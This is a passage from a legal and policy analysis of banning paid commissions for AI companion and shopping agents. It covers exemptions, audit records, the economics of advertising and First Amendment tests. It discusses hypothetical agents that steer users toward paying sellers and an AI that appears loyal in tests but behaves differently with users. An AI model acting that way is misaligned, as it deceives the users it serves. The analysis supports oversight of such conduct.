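The fifth clause goes beyond kickback law, which applies only to payments from someone else. It is closer to the Stark law's limits on doctors referring patients to businesses they own. Without the fifth clause, an operator could buy a mattress company and have the companion recommend its products.

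### Exceptions for shops, fees and comparisons

Shops need an exception for their own assistants. A customer who opens a chat on a mattress shop's website knows that the shop wants to sell mattresses. The assistant should be free to sell them if it makes clear that it represents the shop. Tannenbaum argues that even a shop's sales agent should recommend buying nothing when no product fits. In his pilot, the model made a clear and correct choice of product in three of five cases, both as a salesperson and as a general assistant.

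The exception shouldn't cover an assistant that also shops elsewhere for the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe one such assistant, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can buy products from other companies' websites. In August 2026, they reported that users didn't know how it weighed Amazon's products, profits and advertising relationships against users' interests. A customer may expect Amazon's assistant to promote Amazon's stock, but not to favour an outside seller because that seller pays Amazon.

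A ban on payment also needs an exception for some flat fees, because operators and sellers have legitimate business with each other. A shop might pay an operator to connect its stock list to an assistant or process its orders. The fee should be a published market price for a real service, the same for every seller and independent of recommendations. The assistant must also consider sellers that don't pay. Without these conditions, a mattress maker could pay $1 million a year for a "technical connection" and renew it only if sales were good.

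Comparison services are the most difficult case, since many depend on commissions. Even if every seller pays the same percentage, the service earns more by recommending expensive products. An 8% commission is $120 on a $1,500 mattress but $48 on a $600 one. A safer exception would allow commissions only if they are the same fixed amount for every sale and the service also includes sellers that don't pay and ignores payment in its rankings.

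A fixed fee still gives the service a reason to recommend buying something. The exception should therefore apply only when the user has asked to compare products, not when a companion has suggested the comparison. The companion could send the user to such a service, but the companion's operator couldn't accept anything for the referral.

### Records

A payment ban is easier to check than a rule against biased advice, because every payment should appear in two companies' accounts. Operators and sellers would both have to keep their contracts and report all payments between them, including those they believe are exempt. A regulator could then compare the reports and ask the companies to explain any mismatch, such as a payment that the mattress maker records as $120 per sale and the operator records as a research grant.

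The operator would also keep the instructions behind each version of the system and a record of which products the system considered for each recommendation. These records could leave out the conversation so that inspectors don't have to read about the user's personal troubles. Lange recommends such audit trails for decisions that affect users.

Auditors could then test whether the system still favoured companies that paid lawful fees. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers methods and data for testing whether an AI agent behaves loyally. These tests are useful, but passing one shouldn't excuse an operator's commission, because a system that appears loyal in a test may behave differently with another user.

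### The mattress and the agent that buys

In the mattress case, the 8% commission would be unlawful for both the maker and the operator, even if the companion disclosed it clearly. The companion could still recommend the mattress if the operator earned nothing from the sale, and the maker could buy a labelled ad under the reply. If the companion had already sold the mattress on commission, the operator would owe the user $120, even if the mattress was excellent. The user wouldn't have to prove what the companion would have recommended without the money.

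The ban would be even more useful for an agent that buys without asking. Suppose such an agent pays $450 for something available at $425 because its company has a deal with the seller. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), agency law counts it as a harm when an agent's disloyalty deprives a user of part of the benefit. But this user may be happy with the purchase and never learn about the $25 difference. A disclosure label wouldn't help much, because the user delegated the purchase to avoid having to review it.

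The draft would make the deal itself unlawful. If the agent's company received 8%, or $36, from the deal, it would owe the user the full $36, although the user overpaid by only $25. This is deliberate, because a company that had to return only the $25 could keep $11 and would have little reason to stop.

The draft wouldn't ensure that the agent bought wisely. It might choose the $450 seller because that seller's checkout was easier to use, or buy a mattress for a user who needed a doctor. A duty of loyalty would still help with mistakes and biases that don't involve a payment. The operator could also ask for approval before expensive purchases to give the user a chance to object.

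### Who would pay instead

Replacing commissions may be fairly cheap. Suppose 2% of a companion's users buy the $1,500 mattress in a year. The operator earns $120 from each buyer, an average of $2.40 per user, and could replace this by charging every user 20 cents more a month. Commissions on many other products would raise that figure. But an AI system doesn't need hours of a professional's time for each client, so Britain's problem with access to advice might be less severe for AI.

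Replacing all advertising would be a larger change. In August, OpenAI's ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, or about 83 cents for each weekly ChatGPT user. Ads could earn more than this, since many of these users saw none and the business was growing quickly.

*Monetizing Intelligence* examines the wider question with a mathematical model. It assumes a company with no competitors that commits to a fixed menu of plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Users differ only in how much they value quality. Ads make the service less useful to them, while a better service makes the ads more valuable to the company.

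With subscriptions alone, this company offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because other users would switch from the expensive plan to a good cheap one. Ad revenue makes the cheap plan worth providing. For one set of parameter values in the paper, its formulas imply that the share of users without useful service falls from a half to a quarter. About 42% of users are better off than with subscriptions alone, and a third are worse off.

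People who pay to avoid ads are among those who lose. The company makes its middle plans worse, and because premium subscribers then have a poorer alternative, it can charge them more for the same service. Advertising can therefore bring useful AI to people who wouldn't otherwise get it while costing other users money, even if they never see an ad.

A moderate limit on ads can be better for users than either a ban or no limit. In one example, users' total benefit in the model is 0.049 with ads limited to 78% of the maximum, 0.042 with a ban and 0.032 with no limit. These numbers have no units, and the researchers chose the model's input values to show that the result is possible. With some other values, adding a slight limit where there was none makes users worse off overall.

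The model is a reason to be careful about banning every ad, but it is much less relevant to banning commissions, because it treats biased advice as a general loss of quality and leaves revenue from completed purchases to future research. The draft ban would also let operators keep selling labelled ads, so people who depend on a free plan wouldn't necessarily lose it.

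## Free speech limits on regulating AI advertising

US courts can strike down a rule on AI advertising if it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A state that restricts ordinary speech because of its content must usually prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws survive. Courts are more lenient with restrictions on commercial speech, and even more lenient with rules that only require an advertiser to disclose a fact. An operator challenging a rule would therefore want the court to treat an AI companion's paid mattress suggestion as ordinary conversation. The state would call it advertising, or argue that it isn't speech at all.

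### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The best-known ruling is the May 2025 order in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output was protected speech. She refused, finding that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*).

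Her ruling was narrower than that line suggests. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and the Free Speech Center reports that she let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive it. The two sides settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

A Georgia judge took a different approach the same month. *The Listener's First Amendment* describes Walters v. OpenAI, in which a radio host sued after ChatGPT generated a false story that he was an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host, as a public figure, couldn't show "actual malice", which the First Amendment requires. She applied that requirement as though ChatGPT's output were a publisher's speech.

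In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' own interests and not speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that this view protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The mirror argument doesn't fit the mattress case well, because a companion that favours a paying brand reflects the brand's interests as well as the user's.

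Courts had not definitively decided by July 2026 whether AI has speech rights, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and the case was then at an early stage.

The main argument against First Amendment protection is that a language model doesn't mean anything by its words. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the Garcia court that models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent. Garcia's side also relied on an old case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners claimed that a city had violated his right to free speech. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the judges' reply that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself," so his owners had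 no need to assert the right for him.

Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs. TechFreedom warns in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that a government free to control AI output could use it to rewrite the past and distort people's understanding of the present.

The cat case is less useful to a state that wants to regulate paid recommendations, because here people intended the message. The mattress maker paid for it, and the operator wrote the instruction. A radio commercial is the sponsor's speech even if a synthetic voice reads it, and the same could be true of the companion's pitch. A court could therefore protect the pitch without deciding whether a chatbot can speak. The payment and the instruction make the pitch somebody's speech, but they also make it look like an advertisement.

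### When a friendly suggestion is commercial speech

The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience", and also as speech that proposes a commercial transaction. If an AI companion recommends a mattress and its operator earns an 8% commission, the recommendation fits the second description well. The first is harder to apply if the companion has spent much of the same conversation comforting a user who can't sleep.

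An AI companion's sales pitch probably doesn't get full First Amendment protection just because the companion also comforts the user, since it can comfort the user without selling anything. In Board of Trustees v. Fox (1989), the Supreme Court considered a company that sold housewares at parties in students' dormitory rooms and also taught some home economics there. The Court treated the parties as commercial speech because people can teach home economics without selling housewares.

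This reasoning doesn't extend to everything a commission might influence. If the companion keeps blaming the old bed for the user's poor sleep but never names a product, it is offering an opinion about health. A law prohibiting this would probably face strict scrutiny.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026 made it harder for states to gain more freedom to regulate AI companions by treating them as professional advisers, whom states already regulate. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her work, which consists only of talking. The Court sided with her 8–1. Under the ban, she could support a client's sexual orientation or gender identity but couldn't help a client try to change it, so Colorado was restricting speech by viewpoint. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to reconsider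 under a much stricter test.

In a ruling on conversion therapy, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment, and that professionals' speech isn't a less protected category. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling greatly reduces the power to enforce professional standards on advice. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, expects the ruling to help in lawsuits over online speech. A duty of loyalty that dictated what an AI companion may advise could be challenged on the same grounds.

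However, the decision leaves most advertising rules in place. Chiles wasn't promoting anyone's product for a commission. The Court repeated that states may require factual disclosures in commercial speech and may regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan added that a law restricting speech on a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question."

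### Limits on advertising and on targeting

The usual test for restrictions on advertising comes from a fuel shortage. In December 1973, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It renewed the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, and one of the companies sued. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), using four steps:

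1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails this step, the state may ban it.
2. The state must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest. "Ineffective or remote support" isn't enough.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York's ban failed the last step because it also stopped companies from advertising electrical products that would save energy. Later decisions relaxed this step, requiring a reasonable fit between a rule and its aim rather than the mildest possible rule. But they also require the state to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it.

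Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011) is a further obstacle to limits on targeting. Drug companies tailor their sales pitches using pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribes. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling these records for marketing, and drug companies from using them in marketing, unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law* (2011), the Court objected that Vermont had singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug manufacturers and their marketers. Vermont had also admitted that it wanted to correct an "imbalance" in the marketplace of ideas.

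The Court also rejected Vermont's privacy argument. Inside Privacy quotes the Court as saying that the law "is not drawn to serve that interest", since it prohibited only one use of the records.

Utah's limits on mental health chatbots look vulnerable for similar reasons, because they single out advertising and partly exempt ads for the chatbot itself. A state would have a better defence if it barred operators from using what users confide for anything except running the service. It would also have a stronger privacy interest than Vermont, whose law concerned doctors' professional decisions rather than people's personal troubles.

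### A mandatory "Sponsored" label

A state can more easily defend a rule under the First Amendment when the rule requires advertisers to add information than when it suppresses what they say. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those possible costs. Under Zauderer, the state must show that the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, that it reasonably relates to preventing deception, and that it isn't unduly burdensome.

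The Court narrowed this lenient test in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that the test didn't apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres post a notice saying they had no licence, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was too burdensome.

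A "Sponsored" label should survive a free speech challenge because it states a fact few people would dispute about the operator's own recommendation. The state would need evidence that users mistake paid suggestions for independent ones. The eBook experiment provides some, since most people who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot reported no bias.

The labels in that experiment barely reduced sponsored choices, and an operator would argue that a rule with so little effect burdens speech without any benefit. But the state has to show that the label helps prevent deception, not that it changes what people buy. A user who knows about the commission and buys the mattress anyway hasn't been deceived about the commission. Legislators should therefore say the law's purpose is to tell users who paid. If they write that labels will protect lonely people from bad purchases, operators can use the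 experiment as evidence against that claim.

The operator would have a stronger case against a notice so long or frequent that it drowned out the conversation.

### A mandatory intent disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect. That is much better evidence than a state has for ordinary labels, but their chatbot was arguing about public policy. A law requiring chatbots to disclose their instructions in such arguments would regulate political speech, so Zauderer's lenient test wouldn't apply.

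A disclosure rule limited to paid recommendations has a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. It would require the operator to state facts about its own business, such as "We have told this companion to recommend this brand, and we earn 8% if you buy." The operator could dispute a notice that the companion "is trying to manipulate you", because that is a judgement.

Requiring the operator to publish its full instructions would be legally riskier. The instructions might run to thousands of words, most of them unrelated to the mattress, and cover how the companion discusses religion or politics. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these reports weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. An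 operator would argue that its instructions are similar to those policies.

A large effect can also count against a disclosure. If the disclosure made users reject the companion's good advice too, much as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made people resist accurate corrections, the operator could argue that the state was forcing it to discredit itself. The state would need an experiment on purchases showing that the disclosure helps people discount the paid suggestion, rather than just making them suspicious of everything the companion tells them.

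### A ban on promotion by companions to adults

A ban on AI companions promoting products to adults would be the hardest rule for a state to defend. In Central Hudson, the Supreme Court noted that it had not in recent years approved a blanket ban on commercial speech unless the speech was deceptive or related to unlawful activity. Teaching American History's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* lists two later bans that the Court struck down, on liquor advertising in Rhode Island (1996) and on tobacco advertising near schools in Massachusetts (2001).

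The operator would rely on the principle behind these decisions, that people "will perceive their own best interests if only they are well enough informed". It would argue that the mattress may be good, and that an adult who has read a clear notice can say no. On this view, the state would be keeping accurate information from adults because it doesn't trust them to use it properly.

The Court protects advertising because it helps people choose. The state's best answer is that this reason would be weaker if evidence showed that attached users understand the AI is paid and still can't discount its advice. The state could also cite Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association (1978), in which the Court let Ohio punish a lawyer who had visited an injured 18-year-old in hospital to sign her up as a client. The Court was concerned about a trained persuader pressing a vulnerable person in private, with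 little time to think. An AI companion that recommends a product to a user alone late at night is more like that lawyer than like a billboard. But in 1993 the Court refused to extend the decision to accountants who approached business clients, partly because Florida had no evidence of harm.

Weak results for labels help the state most at the fourth step, where the operator will argue that a label would solve the problem with less restriction on speech. The state can reply that labels did little in the book experiment. However, that experiment couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, and no one has tested whether an intent disclosure affects purchases. A judge could reasonably tell the state to try such a disclosure before banning anything.

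On present evidence, the ban would probably fail. To defend it, a state would need a study showing that paid pitches lead adults who already have a bond with an AI companion to make worse purchases. The study would also have to show that much of this harm remains after a plain commission notice or an intent disclosure. The evidence needn't be perfect. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld, by 5–4, a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Florida Bar had supported the rule with a two-year study that included surveys of the public.

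The ban would be easier to defend if it let the operator show a labelled ad under the reply, so that users could still learn about the product. It should also cover every paid statement about a product, including criticism of a rival. If it covered only praise, the operator could cite Chiles to argue that the ban discriminates by viewpoint.

A state that puts a label rule and a ban in the same law can honestly defend both by claiming that labels inform people, while the ban protects those whom the information doesn't help. Without that explanation, the state seems to be arguing both that labels work and that they don't.

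Banning the commission might be easier to defend than banning the sales pitch, because the companion could still recommend the mattress without being paid. The state would argue that it was regulating a business arrangement, as it does with kickbacks. But Vermont also described its law as a commercial regulation, and the Court didn't accept that argument.

### More room for legislators in Europe

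Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects advertising too, but expressly allows restrictions necessary to protect health or the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments more discretion over commercial speech than over political speech. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, and often accept a legislature's reasonable judgement about a risk where a US court would demand evidence.

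Tobacco advertising shows how much EU and US limits on regulation can differ. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on some tobacco advertising. Five years later the EU's Court of Justice upheld a much broader ban, which covered newspapers, radio and online advertising. A European ban on promotion by companion chatbots would still have to be proportionate, but legislators probably wouldn't have to wait for a long experiment on people's attachment to the chatbots.
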